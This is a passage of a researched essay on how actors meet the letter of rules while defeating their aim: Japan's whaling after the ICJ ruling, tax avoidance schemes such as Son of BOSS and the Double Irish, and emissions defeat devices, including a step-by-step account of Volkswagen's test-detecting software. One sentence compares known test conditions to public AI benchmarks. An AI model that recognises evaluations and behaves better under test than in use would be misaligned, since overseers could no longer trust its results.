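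The judges had listed seven factors that a court "may" consider, such as the scale of killing, the time frame and the scientific output. The Government of Japan's *Research Plan for New Scientific Whale Research Program in the Antarctic Ocean* numbered them Elements 1 to 7. An accompanying document, the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *The Judgment of the International Court of Justice*, matched the court's criticisms with remedies, so that a flexible standard became something close to a checklist. For instance, the court had objected that the earlier programme was open-ended, so Japan now proposed a 12-year period with a review after six.

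The new programme was still a real change, with a target of 333 minke whales a year, about three-fifths below the old one but more than three times the catch of 2012–13. An expert panel of the commission's scientific committee nevertheless concluded in 2015 that the proposal "does not demonstrate the need for lethal sampling", and thought a gap of two or three years in the data would do little harm. Japan objected in its *Proponents’ preliminary response to the Report of the Expert Panel* that the panel seemed to want every conceivable non-lethal method tested first. It proposed to begin killing whales while it continued to study the alternatives, and would treat an alternative as practicable only if it yielded the same data, in sufficient quantity and quality, at a "realistic and reasonable" cost.

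No court ever settled the point. On 6 October 2015 Japan removed disputes about living marine resources from its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, which made it harder for anyone to apply the court's test again. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs linked the change to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which has its own dispute procedures. ILA Reporter's *Whaling Case Revisited* (2015) interpreted the change as an attempt to prevent another challenge to Japanese whaling. The fleet resumed killing whales in the Antarctic that winter under a programme Japan had revised to meet the court's test.

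In December 2018 Japan announced that it would leave the convention, complaining that other members had ignored one of the convention's two aims (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2018). The preamble provides both for conserving whale stocks and for "the orderly development of the whaling industry", so Katz's argument that a law may be a bargain without a single purpose has some force here. Japan's permits undermined the moratorium, but Japan could say that the moratorium's supporters had abandoned half of the original treaty. The court had avoided this dispute by measuring the programme against the objectives Japan itself had stated.

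From July 2019 Japan hunted whales commercially in its own waters and stopped hunting them in the Antarctic. NEWREP-A ended early, after the 2018–19 season, according to the Institute of Cetacean Research, the Japanese body that ran the programmes. Japan's open departure from the commission therefore ended the Antarctic catch, which the judgment had only reduced. The commercial ban still applies to the commission's members. In 2026 Antigua and Barbuda, with Palau and other co-sponsors, proposed a resolution that might have led the commission to allow commercial whaling again. It was withdrawn on the last day of the meeting, Kessler (2026) reported in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*.

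## How did tax avoiders stay within the law, and what reduced avoidance?

Taxpayers cannot leave a tax code the way Japan left the whaling convention, and courts can decide whether a disputed arrangement legally reduces the tax owed. Tax law therefore has a longer record than treaties do of how judges treat conduct that fits a rule's wording. The British government also estimates each year how much avoidance remains, although these estimates are not very reliable.

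### Form and substance

In 1935 the highest courts of the United States and Britain decided two cases, four months apart, that lawyers still cite as opposites. In the American case, Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in another company. She wanted to sell the shares and keep the money, but she would have owed more tax if her company paid her a dividend than if she made a capital gain. Congress had exempted corporate reorganisations from tax, so her company transferred the shares to a new corporation, which issued its own stock to her. Within a few days the new corporation dissolved and gave her the shares, which she sold. According to the US Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the new corporation did no other business.

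Each step fitted the statute's definition of a reorganisation, but the court taxed Gregory as if she had received a dividend. The judges accepted that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax. According to Freeman Law's *Gregory v. Helvering*, her motive did not matter because the transaction "upon its face lies outside the plain intent of the statute". Congress had meant to exempt companies that were rearranging a business, and Gregory's transaction did not do that.

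In the British case, the Duke of Westminster owed surtax, an extra tax on high incomes. He could deduct annual payments from his income but not the wages of his household staff. His solicitors therefore drew up deeds promising the staff fixed sums for seven years in recognition of past service. According to Stevens (2013), the staff understood that they would not claim more pay for future work. The tax authority argued that the Duke's gardener was in substance still earning wages. The House of Lords rejected that argument by four to one in *Inland Revenue Comrs v Duke of Westminster* (1935). Lord Tomlin said that "every man is entitled if he can to order his affairs" so as to owe less tax.

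The two cases differed in their facts as well as in the judges' attitudes. Gregory's new corporation did nothing except reduce her tax, whereas the Duke's deeds bound him to keep paying a gardener even if he resigned the next day. The Duke had therefore accepted a small cost of the kind Fleischer describes. Still, the Lords had refused to look past legal form, and British advisers relied on that refusal for more than forty years.

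By the 1970s specialists were selling tax schemes that had almost no real economic effect. In *Ramsay (W T) Ltd v Commissioners of Inland Revenue* (1981), a House of Lords case, a farming company had made a taxable gain and bought a ready-made scheme to produce a matching loss. It acquired a small company and lent it two equal sums at 11 per cent interest. It then used a right in the loan terms to cut the interest on one loan to nothing and double it on the other. The second loan rose in value, and the shares in the small company fell by about as much. The farming company sold the second loan at a profit it said was exempt from tax, and claimed the fall in the shares as a loss. Overall it had lost little more than the cost of the scheme. The judges considered the steps as a whole, found no real loss and refused the claim.

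Three years later, in *Furniss (Inspector of Taxes) v Dawson*, the Lords extended this approach to a scheme whose steps had lasting legal effects. A family had postponed tax by selling shares through an Isle of Man company, and the judges treated the arrangement as a direct sale to the final buyer. In 2001, however, the Lords allowed a company to deduct interest it had paid to its owner, a pension scheme, with money borrowed from that same scheme, because interest paid with borrowed money is still paid. Lord Nicholls explained that *Ramsay* had not created a new principle. Judges were to work out what a transaction really was and then ask whether the statute, read for its purpose, covered it, so a scheme's chances still depend on the statute's wording.

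### Son of BOSS, a shelter sold in bulk

American judges had looked to the substance of transactions since *Gregory*, but this did not stop accountants, banks and law firms from selling shelters in the late 1990s. One of the most profitable was Son of BOSS, named after an earlier shelter called the bond and option sales strategy. It counted an asset and ignored the liability that came with it. Suppose an investor has just made $10 million by selling her company and owes $2 million in capital gains tax, at a rate of 20 per cent.

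1. She buys an option from a bank for $10 million and sells the bank a nearly identical one for $9.9 million. She has spent $100,000.
2. She puts both options into a partnership. Her stake is worth about $100,000, because what the partnership may have to pay on one option nearly cancels what it may receive on the other.
3. For tax purposes she records the cost of her stake as $10 million. She counts the option she bought and leaves out the obligation under the one she sold, arguing that a payment which may never fall due is not a liability.
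4. The partnership winds up and gives her foreign currency worth $100,000. Under the partnership tax rules, her recorded cost of $10 million now attaches to the currency.
5. She sells the currency for $100,000 and reports a loss of $9.9 million. Her taxable gain falls to $100,000 and her tax to $20,000.

The argument in the third step came from a 1975 US Tax Court decision. In a case unrelated to shelters, the court held that an obligation under an option was not a liability for partnership purposes. Advisers later used that holding to design a shelter they could sell.

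The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) announced in August 2000 that it would not accept the losses, and participants then had to disclose the transaction. In 2003 the Treasury issued regulations that counted the missing liability, retroactive to October 1999. The IRS also used summonses to get client lists from promoters. In 2004 it offered a reduced penalty to users who gave up the whole loss, and within a year more than 1,100 taxpayers had paid over $3.2 billion. In 2005 the accounting firm KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing over a group of shelters that included a version of this one, and agreed to pay $456 million. It admitted making false statements in the opinion letters it gave clients, so part of this business was fraud and not creative compliance.

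Most courts that considered Son of BOSS rejected the losses because the transactions had no economic substance. Some users still avoided the tax or the penalty for other reasons. In *Home Concrete* (2012), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the IRS had missed its deadline. The agency had six years instead of three if a taxpayer "omits" income, but the majority ruled that overstating a cost was not omitting income. In another case, the courts disallowed the losses but imposed no penalty because the investors had relied on professional advice.

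Congress dealt with that last defence in 2010 when it wrote the economic substance doctrine into the tax code. A transaction must now meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than tax. Some courts had accepted either one alone. A taxpayer who fails the test owes a penalty of 20 per cent of the underpaid tax, or 40 per cent if the return did not disclose the transaction. Relying on a lawyer's opinion is no defence against the penalty.

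Son of BOSS had died out before Congress codified the doctrine. Congress's estimators expected codification to raise only about $4.5 billion over ten years, and until 2022 IRS examiners needed a senior executive's approval to invoke the doctrine. In 2023 a federal district court applied it against Liberty Global, a telecoms group that had used a gap in the 2017 tax reform to shelter a gain of about $2.4 billion. The company appealed. The penalty probably matters more than the definition, because before 2010 a buyer who lost in court might owe only the original tax and interest, so trying a doubtful shelter cost little.

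### Making promoters disclose their schemes

The British tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), often learned of a scheme only when users' tax returns arrived, by which time the promoter had sold it widely. Since 1 August 2004, as HMRC's *Tax avoidance disclosure statistics* (2006) sets out, the law has required disclosure of arrangements that give a tax advantage, under a regime called Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS). A promoter must report a scheme if a tax advantage is one of its main expected benefits and it has at least one listed "hallmark", such as a premium fee or a wish to keep the idea secret from competitors. Disclosure gives officials time to draft a change in the law and helps them identify whose returns to check, but it does not make a scheme unlawful.

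Promoters disclosed 2,289 schemes under the UK's Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS) rules up to 2011–12, according to the National Audit Office's *Tax avoidance* (2012). The report also counts 93 changes to tax law that HMRC had initiated since the rules began, and finds that the larger accountancy firms had become less active in the market. The law changes are the clearest effect of DOTAS, since officials can only close a gap once they know about it. It is harder to tell how much DOTAS influenced the larger firms, because they had also seen what happened to KPMG in America.

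Early warning did not change the users' incentives. They kept the tax advantage until HMRC proved that a scheme failed, which could take years of litigation, so even a failed scheme worked as a long interest-free loan. In 2012 HMRC had 41,000 open avoidance cases involving individuals and smaller companies, with £10.2 billion of tax at risk. Parliament responded in 2014 by letting HMRC demand the disputed tax upfront from users of disclosed schemes, which removed the benefit of delay.

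That also gave promoters a new reason not to disclose. HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (2025) reports that disclosures have declined over time. The decline could mean that there are fewer schemes or that promoters are disclosing a smaller share of them. The document also describes promoters who redesign schemes to sidestep the hallmarks or rely on "tenuous arguments" that none applies, so promoters now practise creative compliance with the disclosure rule itself. HMRC gained powers in 2021 to register a scheme whether or not the promoter agreed, and had used them on 48 schemes by the end of 2024.

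The customers for avoidance schemes have changed too. The Duke of Westminster had solicitors to draft his deeds, whereas many of the people using schemes in 2019–20 were agency staff paid through umbrella companies, which employ workers on behalf of other businesses. Most schemes now on sale are "disguised remuneration", in which a worker receives a small taxed wage and the rest as a supposed loan or grant. The courts have agreed with HMRC that these schemes fail. HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2019 to 2020)* (2022) found that the number of employers using schemes fell from about 6,000 in 2013–14 to 1,000 in 2019–20, while individual users rose from 23,000 to 28,000. About a fifth of these individuals worked in hospital activities, and nine in ten reported an income below £50,000, although the schemes themselves lowered reported income. More than half had used a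 scheme before, sometimes apparently the same one under a different name.

The number of people using avoidance schemes jumped to 41,000 in 2017–18, which HMRC attributed mainly to better detection through payroll data, and was 36,000 in 2022–23. Some 20 to 30 promoter organisations now sell most of the schemes, and few of their people belong to a professional body. Pressure seems to have driven reputable advisers out of the market, leaving it to people with no reputation to lose.

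### A general rule and the complaint about uncertainty

A general anti-avoidance rule lets an authority cancel a tax advantage without first finding a flaw in the scheme's use of a particular provision. Britain adopted one in 2013, called the general anti-abuse rule. It applies to arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the tax provisions (quoted in Warren and Langan, *International Tax 2026*, 2026). Under this test, which lawyers call the double reasonableness test, HMRC must show that nobody could reasonably consider the arrangement reasonable. It is not enough that HMRC, or even a judge, considers it unreasonable.

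HMRC must also consult an independent advisory panel before applying the rule. The panel's first published opinion, in 2017, concerned a company that had rewarded employees in gold bullion through a chain of trusts and obligations. Earlier schemes had used fine wine in a similar way. The panel found that it was not reasonable to enter into the arrangement or to carry it out. A taxpayer who loses under the rule can owe a penalty of 60 per cent of the tax at stake.

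The rule's effect barely shows in the litigation figures. HMRC won 86 per cent of avoidance cases in 2011–12, before the rule existed, and Ross Martin's *Tax avoidance litigation league table* puts its success rate between 86 and 88 per cent from 2021–22 to 2023–24. Judges who followed *Ramsay* were already ruling against most schemes that reached them, and HMRC chooses which cases to fight. The rule may have deterred advisers from selling some schemes, but nobody counts schemes that were never sold.

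Critics object that such powers make tax uncertain, as professional bodies did when judges began to look at the substance of transactions in the 1980s. The double reasonableness test was a response to this worry. Graham Aaronson, the barrister whose 2011 study led to the rule, rejected a broader version because it would have undermined the certainty that ordinary tax planning needs. The remaining uncertainty falls mostly on people whose tax planning is close to the limits of the law, so McBarnet and Whelan's reply to the formalists still applies.

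That reply is harder to make for the newest measures against promoters. HMRC proposed in 2025 that failing to disclose a scheme should be a crime regardless of intent, with up to two years in prison. The Finance Bill that followed included a general ban on promoting schemes that do not work. LexisNexis' *Finance Bill 2026* (2025) warned that the changes would reach "a far broader population" than the promoters the government talked about, and Tax Journal reported that the Chartered Institute of Taxation was concerned about uncertainty and unintended effects. The 2013 rule takes away a tax advantage and gives the taxpayer the benefit of any reasonable doubt. Advisers facing criminal liability need at least as much protection, because an honest adviser who fears prosecution may refuse to advise on a lawful arrangement.

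### Has avoidance in Britain fallen?

HMRC's "tax gap" is the difference between the tax it collects and the tax it thinks it should collect. HMRC attributes part of the gap to avoidance, and successive editions of the estimate show that part shrinking, though by different amounts.

| Edition | Avoidance in 2005–06 | Latest year in that edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £3.7 billion | £1.7 billion (2018–19) |
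| 2022 | £4.8 billion | £1.2 billion (2020–21) |
| 2025 | No comparable figure | £0.7 billion (2023–24) |

The first row comes from HMRC's announcement of the 2020 edition and the second from *Tax Gap steady despite pandemic*. On those figures avoidance fell by 54 or 75 per cent, and much of the difference comes from HMRC's differing estimates for 2005–06. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025) used a new method but did not apply it as far back as 2005–06, so subtracting £0.7 billion from £4.8 billion would mix a change in behaviour with a change in measurement.

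Tax Research UK had already complained in *I would love the UK to have reliable tax gap data* (2017) that HMRC had revised its figure for 2008–09 every year since first publishing it. Recent revisions have instead been upward. HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026) shows that the overall gap for 2022–23 was first put at 4.8 per cent of all tax due, then 5.7 and then 6.6. The 2026 edition also stopped giving the gap for each type of behaviour as a percentage of tax due. TaxWatch criticised this in *The tax gap seems to be getting worse* (2026) because it makes trends in avoidance harder to follow.

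What HMRC counts as avoidance matters as much as the revisions to its estimate. It counts disputes over what the law means separately, under "legal interpretation". In 2019–20 it attributed £5.8 billion to legal interpretation and £1.5 billion to avoidance. A company with a good legal argument and a tax motive could belong in either category. The estimate also leaves out multinational arrangements that British law cannot reach.

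Even so, avoidance probably fell a lot. Every edition shows a large fall, which is consistent with the retreat of the big firms and the drop in employers using schemes. It is harder to tell how much each measure contributed, because disclosure, faster legislation, upfront payment, the general rule and hostile judges overlapped, and no comparable group of taxpayers was unaffected. From the order of events, I think disclosure and upfront payment mattered more than the general rule, since disclosure gave officials more information and upfront payment reduced what users gained by waiting.

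### The Double Irish and Apple

Multinational companies needed artificial losses less because they could choose where to report real profits. Several American technology and drug companies used the Double Irish, which relied on a difference in how Ireland and the United States decided where a company was resident. Ireland went by where directors managed the company, and the United States by where it was registered. Irish law therefore treated a company registered in Ireland but managed from Bermuda as resident in Bermuda, while American law treated it as Irish.

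In a typical chain, the American parent transferred the foreign rights to its software to such a company, here called Holding. Holding licensed the rights to a Dutch company, which licensed them to a second Irish company, Sales, with real offices and staff. Suppose Sales earns €100 million from customers across Europe and spends €20 million running the business. It pays €78 million in royalties to the Dutch company, leaving €2 million of profit. At Ireland's 12.5 per cent rate, it owes €250,000 instead of the €10 million it would owe without the royalty. The Dutch company keeps a small fee and passes the rest to Holding in Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax. The chain included the Dutch company because Ireland would have withheld tax on a royalty paid directly to Bermuda. American rules let the parent treat its foreign subsidiaries as a single company, so the royalties between them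 did not count for American tax purposes, and the United States did not tax the profits until the parent brought them home.

Google moved €19.9 billion through its Dutch company to Bermuda in 2017. Ireland had already changed its residence rule by then. From January 2015 it treated newly registered companies as resident unless a tax treaty said otherwise, but it gave existing structures until the end of 2020. In 2018 the United States began taxing companies' foreign profits as they were earned, at a reduced rate, and in 2021 the Netherlands introduced a withholding tax on royalties to low-tax countries. Google gave up the arrangement around the end of 2019. Because the three countries acted at nearly the same time, Ireland's change cannot fully explain Google's decision.

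Much of the tax saving survived after the chain ended, and not all the profits went back to where the customers were. Some large groups, including Google's parent, moved their rights to the United States. Others moved them to Ireland, which let companies deduct the cost of buying such rights from their own affiliates.

Apple's arrangement worked differently from a Double Irish, although it is often called one. Two Apple companies registered in Ireland were tax resident nowhere. Irish tax rulings of 1991 and 2007 let them assign most of their profits to "head offices" that had no staff or premises. The European Commission calculated that one of the companies paid an effective rate of 0.005 per cent in 2014. In 2016 it decided that the rulings were illegal state aid, a selective advantage that distorts competition, and ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion plus interest. A lower court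 annulled the decision in 2020, but the EU's Court of Justice restored it in a final judgment on 10 September 2024. The Court held that the profits belonged to the Irish branches because the head offices could not have managed the rights that generated those profits.

The court found that Ireland had broken state aid law, not that Apple had evaded tax. Apple had followed rulings that the Irish authorities gave it. State aid law is also a less general remedy than one might infer from the sum, since the Commission lost similar cases over Starbucks, Fiat and Amazon. It won the Apple case largely because the head offices were so empty.

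### The 15 per cent minimum tax

Closing one structure at a time left companies free to look for the next, so in 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax that depends less on how a company is structured. The tax covers groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. A group works out its effective tax rate in each country, and if the rate is below 15 per cent, it owes a top-up to 15 per cent on its profits there, after an allowance for payroll and physical assets. If a group makes €100 million of profit in a country where it pays no tax and has no staff or physical assets, the top-up is €15 million. The low-tax country can collect it first. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

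This order gives a tax haven a reason to charge the tax itself, because otherwise another government gets the money. Bermuda introduced a 15 per cent corporate income tax in 2025 for groups above the same €750 million threshold. The change is hard to explain without the agreement.

The United States never adopted the system, and the other countries gave way after it threatened retaliatory taxes. Under a deal of January 2026, groups with an American parent are exempt from top-ups collected by the parent's country or by third countries. They still owe any top-up that a low-tax country charges on profits made there. Otherwise they face only American minimum taxes, including one on foreign profits that averages results across countries, so that high tax in Germany can offset low tax elsewhere. A haven that hosts mainly American groups now has less reason to charge 15 per cent. HMRC's *Annual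 report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) attributes a slight shortfall in revenue from its compliance work, £50.2 billion against a target of £50.4 billion, mainly to these changes.

Estimates of how much profit multinationals shift vary widely. The EU Tax Observatory, a research centre, put it at about $1 trillion in 2022, or 35 per cent of the profits they earned outside their home countries. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, estimated in 2024 that companies shift $1.42 trillion a year, costing governments $348 billion in tax. The economists Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson argue that such figures can be far too high, because American statistics may count the same profit again each time it passes up a chain of subsidiaries. Correcting for this double counting lowered one estimate of the American loss in 2012 from at least 30 per cent of corporate tax revenue to between 4 and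 8 per cent.

The Observatory's researchers found little sign that the share of profits in havens fell after 2015, when governments began coordinating against profit shifting. In 2024, economists at the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that hosted the negotiations, projected that the minimum tax would cut shifted profits by about half and raise $155 billion to $192 billion a year. They made that projection before the exemption for American groups, which own many of the companies with the most profit to shift.

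## How did vehicle makers pass emissions tests and pollute on the road?

For a long time, officials who approved new cars had less evidence than a tax inspector, who can ask to see the documents behind a scheme. They judged a car by its exhaust emissions in a laboratory and could not see what its engine computer was doing, so makers could design cars to run cleaner in the test than on the road.

### A test that a car can recognise

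In the laboratory, a technician drives the car on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A motor makes the rollers imitate the resistance a car meets on the road, and bags collect the exhaust for analysis. The technician must match a prescribed speed each second. The main American test imitates a 17.8-kilometre city trip and takes about 31 minutes. Regulators publish all the conditions so that any laboratory can repeat the test and every maker faces the same one. But this also lets engineers study the test in advance, which is a weakness of public benchmarks for AI models too.

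Engineers can lawfully use that knowledge to tune an engine to run best at the speeds the test covers, or to choose tyres that roll easily. A car designed this way may do better in the test than it usually does on the road, but under the same conditions it behaves the same in both places.

A defeat device changes how the emission controls themselves work. American rules start from a wider category, any part of the design that senses something such as temperature, speed or gear and adjusts the emission controls in response. Modern engines need many of these. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), an audit of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), makers must disclose all of them. One that weakens the controls in normal driving is an illegal defeat device unless it meets one of four exceptions:

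- The standard tests substantially cover the conditions in which it operates.
- The vehicle needs it as protection against damage or accident.
- It operates only while the engine is starting.
- It serves an emergency vehicle that needs it.

Most disputes concern the second exception, because weakening the emission controls nearly always reduces wear on some part of the engine. The EPA accepts that some defeat devices result from poor design rather than an intent to cheat.

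### From temperature switches to truck engines

The first defeat devices worked without software. According to The Independent, the EPA accused Volkswagen on 23 July 1973 of fitting cars with switches that turned off pollution controls at low temperatures. The controls stayed on between about 20 and 30°C, the temperature range of the test. Volkswagen had sold about 25,000 cars with the switches, and in March 1974 it paid $120,000, less than $5 a car, without admitting wrongdoing.

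General Motors built Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995 with a device that made the engine burn a richer fuel mixture when the driver turned on the climate control. This fixed a stalling problem but raised carbon monoxide emissions to as much as three times the limit, according to *Volkswagen isn't the first auto company accused of rigging tests* (Biesecker, 2015). Laboratories ran the test with the air conditioning off, so they missed the increase. General Motors settled for $45 million. The standard American tests now include one with the air conditioner running.

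The biggest case before 2015 concerned trucks. In October 1998 seven makers of heavy-duty diesel engines, which together held 95 per cent of the American market, settled charges that they had put defeat devices in 1.3 million engines. This software allegedly switched the engines to a dirtier setting on the highway, where they emitted up to three times the limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and acid rain. The Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) put the excess NOx for 1998 alone at 1.3 million tons, 6 per cent of NOx from all American cars, trucks and industry. The companies agreed to spend over $1 billion, mostly on cleaner engines and new testing. The civil penalty was $83.4 million, or about $64 an engine.

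No court ruled on the charges. The makers denied them and claimed that the EPA had known about their designs for years and had approved the testing. Margo Oge, who ran the agency's office for vehicle pollution, said that her staff had found out only in 1997, after one company's engine failed a test and they examined it more closely, and that none of the companies had disclosed the devices. It was hard for the makers to fight the charges because they were working under temporary certificates. A vice president of Mack Trucks told Transport Topics, in *"EPA Betrayed Us"*, that the agency "held a gun to our head" by threatening to withhold the next year's certificates. If the makers' account was true, they had exploited a weak test with the regulator's knowledge, which is much closer to creative compliance than what Volkswagen did later.

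The settlements required the makers to pass extra tests. The EPA also wrote "not-to-exceed" limits, which cap emissions across a wide range of speeds and loads instead of averaging them over one known test cycle. Engine makers challenged these limits, then agreed to a compromise. The EPA's *Final Rule on In-Use Testing Program for Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines and Vehicles* (2005) put it into effect. Makers would test customers' trucks on the road with portable instruments, and the EPA could enforce the results starting with the 2007 model year. Until then, testing an engine already in service had meant removing it from the truck and sending it to a laboratory. West Virginia University (2002) had developed a portable measuring system as part of its work under the settlements.

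### How a road test exposed Volkswagen

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, later hired the same university to put portable instruments on diesel cars. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) drove three cars over five routes in California. California's regulator also tested two of them in its laboratory. The NOx limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

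| Car | NOx on the road | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, under half the limit |
| C | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hilly rural roads | Not tested |

Cars A and B were Volkswagens. The researchers did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned against generalising from three cars. Innocent explanations were also possible, since hills raised emissions in all three cars, and car B met the limit on flat stretches of highway with the cruise control on.

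Volkswagen took advantage of this uncertainty. For more than a year it blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began a recall to update the software. California officials retested the updated cars and found only limited improvement. They and the EPA then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the results, and it admitted to the device in September 2015. The EPA publicly accused the company on 18 September. The affected cars could emit up to 40 times the NOx limit. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts their number at about 590,000, including models with larger engines that the agency added to the case in November.

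By January 2017, the Justice Department's case had led to $4.3 billion in civil and criminal penalties, or roughly $7,300 a car, and the indictment of six executives and employees. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges that March. Part of its conduct resembles creative compliance, because its cars satisfied the test procedure. But the company passed the test by breaking two other rules. The EPA's *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations* explains that the Clean Air Act explicitly bans devices that bypass or defeat emission controls. Volkswagen also hid the software from officials who were entitled to know about it.

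### What the software did

The clearest public account of the device comes from computer scientists who took the engine software apart in 2017. Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, found that the code labelled its test detector an "acoustic condition", as though it dealt with engine noise. It worked in four steps:

1. When the engine started, the computer checked air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. If all were within broad limits, it assumed that a test was under way and ran the engine cleanly.
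2. It then tracked the time *t* since the car had first passed a set speed, and the distance *d* driven.
3. For each known test profile, it stored a lowest and a highest plausible distance at each time. If *d* fell outside that range, the computer ruled out that profile for the rest of the trip.
4. Once it had ruled out every profile, it switched to its road settings.

A car travelling at 110 kilometres an hour covers the distance of the American city test in under ten minutes instead of 31, so the computer would rule out that test early in a motorway trip. The detector did not need to recognise every road trip, because a car that stayed in its test settings merely ran cleanly for longer than necessary. Its design also made an accidental switch to the road settings unlikely in the laboratory, where it could have made the car fail.

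Engineers refined the detector over time. The earliest versions stored no distance profiles, later ones stored seven, and from 2009 some stored ten. Three of the ten also included a check for whether the steering wheel had turned more than 20 degrees, since a driver on rollers does not need to steer.

In road mode, the computer could change the fuel injection and send less exhaust gas back through the engine. Recirculating exhaust lowers NOx but produces more soot, which wears out the filter that traps it. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the rules required 120,000. By that account, the company used the device to avoid paying for better hardware.

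Bosch supplied the engine computers and wrote the code, and the car makers set the values that controlled it. Contag and colleagues examined 926 versions of the software and found a potential defeat device of this type in 406. They got many of the files from websites for people who modify their cars, so they could not be certain that every document was authentic, but the code matched the documents where they checked.

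They also found a simpler device in the Fiat 500X. For the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, about the length of a standard test, the software let the car clean its NOx trap more often. Fiat Chrysler had said in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test or to run emission controls "only under laboratory testing". A timer arguably fits that wording, because the car behaves the same way at the start of every trip.

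### Why the truck settlements did not protect the car market

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Manufacturer-Run In-Use Testing Program for Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines* (2005) required on-road testing only for diesel engines in vehicles above 8,500 pounds. Car makers had to test privately owned cars after 10,000 and 50,000 miles, but they used the standard laboratory cycles. Those tests could reveal a catalyst that had worn out early, but not software that recognised the cycle.

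The EPA told its auditors that it missed the fraud because diesels were a tiny share of American cars and did not seem to merit special attention, Volkswagen had not disclosed the software, and the agency relied on standard tests that could not detect it. Outside experts told the auditors that there had been no clear warning signs, according to Fox Business' *Audit*. These explanations are only partly convincing, because the EPA had brought defeat-device cases against car makers in the 1970s and 1990s and had used portable instruments on trucks since the 1990s. It had also made cheating more tempting by lowering the NOx limit for diesel cars from 1.25 grams a mile in the mid-1990s to 0.07 for the Volkswagen Jetta, although the EPA cautions that the two standards are not strictly comparable.

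The truck settlements helped expose Volkswagen, but only indirectly and late. Daniel Carder, who led the team that exposed the company, had belonged to the university group that pioneered portable testing under the 1998 settlement, according to Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Scandal Harkens Back to Truck Engine Makers’ 1998 Battle With EPA*. After 2015 the EPA added what it calls special testing, which uses new test cycles, variations on the standard ones, and portable instruments. The agency's auditors found that special testing had caught violations by other makers.

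### Thermal windows and the engine-protection exception

Europe had many more diesel cars than America, and the dispute there was less clear-cut. EU law bans defeat devices but allows one that is "justified in terms of protecting the engine against damage or accident". After 2015, national authorities found that many makers' diesels emitted several times the NOx limit on the road. Most of these makers denied using anything like Volkswagen's test detector, but many used a "thermal window", software that recirculated exhaust fully only within a certain range of outside temperatures.

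Makers said that in cold air the recirculated exhaust gas leaves deposits, which clog the valves and can eventually damage the engine. The problem is real, but the European test was run at 20 to 30°C, so makers could use a temperature window that kept the controls fully on during the test and reduced them through much of a northern winter. Until 2016, makers did not have to describe such strategies in detail to the approval authorities, and officials had seldom challenged them.

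The EU Court of Justice first interpreted the exception on 17 December 2020, in a French criminal case about software that recognised the approval test (case C-693/18). It held that the exception covers only protection against sudden and exceptional damage. Slowing the ageing or clogging of an engine does not qualify, so the makers lost their main argument.

On 14 July 2022 the court applied this reasoning to thermal windows in three Austrian cases. The cars were Volkswagens that had received a software update to remove the original test detector. The updated software, which the German authority had approved, recirculated exhaust fully only between 15 and 33°C and below 1,000 metres of altitude. The judges held that Europeans normally drive outside those limits too, so the updated software also contained a defeat device. A maker could justify such a device only if it prevented an immediate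 risk of damage serious enough to endanger people while driving, and if no other technical solution had existed when the car was designed. Even then, the exception could not cover a device that operated for most of the year, because the exception would then apply more often than the ban.

In July 2026, an English judge read the same definition more narrowly in the first liability trial of claims by about 1.6 million owners against many makers. In the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), Lady Justice Cockerill held that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and operate with the purpose of making the emission controls work better during it. It was not enough for the owners to show that the controls worked less well on the road. Of 20 sample vehicles, one Mercedes and two Peugeot-Citroën models had prohibited devices, according to Leigh Day (2026), a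 law firm for the owners. She cleared the Ford, Renault and Nissan vehicles. The narrow definition still covers Volkswagen's original software, which another High Court judge had found unlawful in an earlier case, according to Just Auto's *UK court rules Volkswagen cheated emissions tests*.

Cockerill disagreed with the EU court mainly about what counts as a defeat device. She agreed that the engine-protection exception requires an immediate risk of damage that creates a specific hazard on the road. Both sides in the English case accepted that the cars did not have to meet the laboratory limits outside the laboratory, which makes a definition centred on the test easier to defend. The EU judges gave more weight to the law's aim of reducing NOx in normal use. Cockerill added that under a wider definition she would have found more unlawful devices, including some in cars from each of the five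 lead makers, but that most of the allegations would still have failed.

The judge refused permission to appeal in October 2026, and Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026) reported that the owners would have to apply to the Court of Appeal. They intend to do so, according to Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026). Thermal windows like Volkswagen's are unlawful in the EU, but the law in England may still change.

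### What road tests did to NOx

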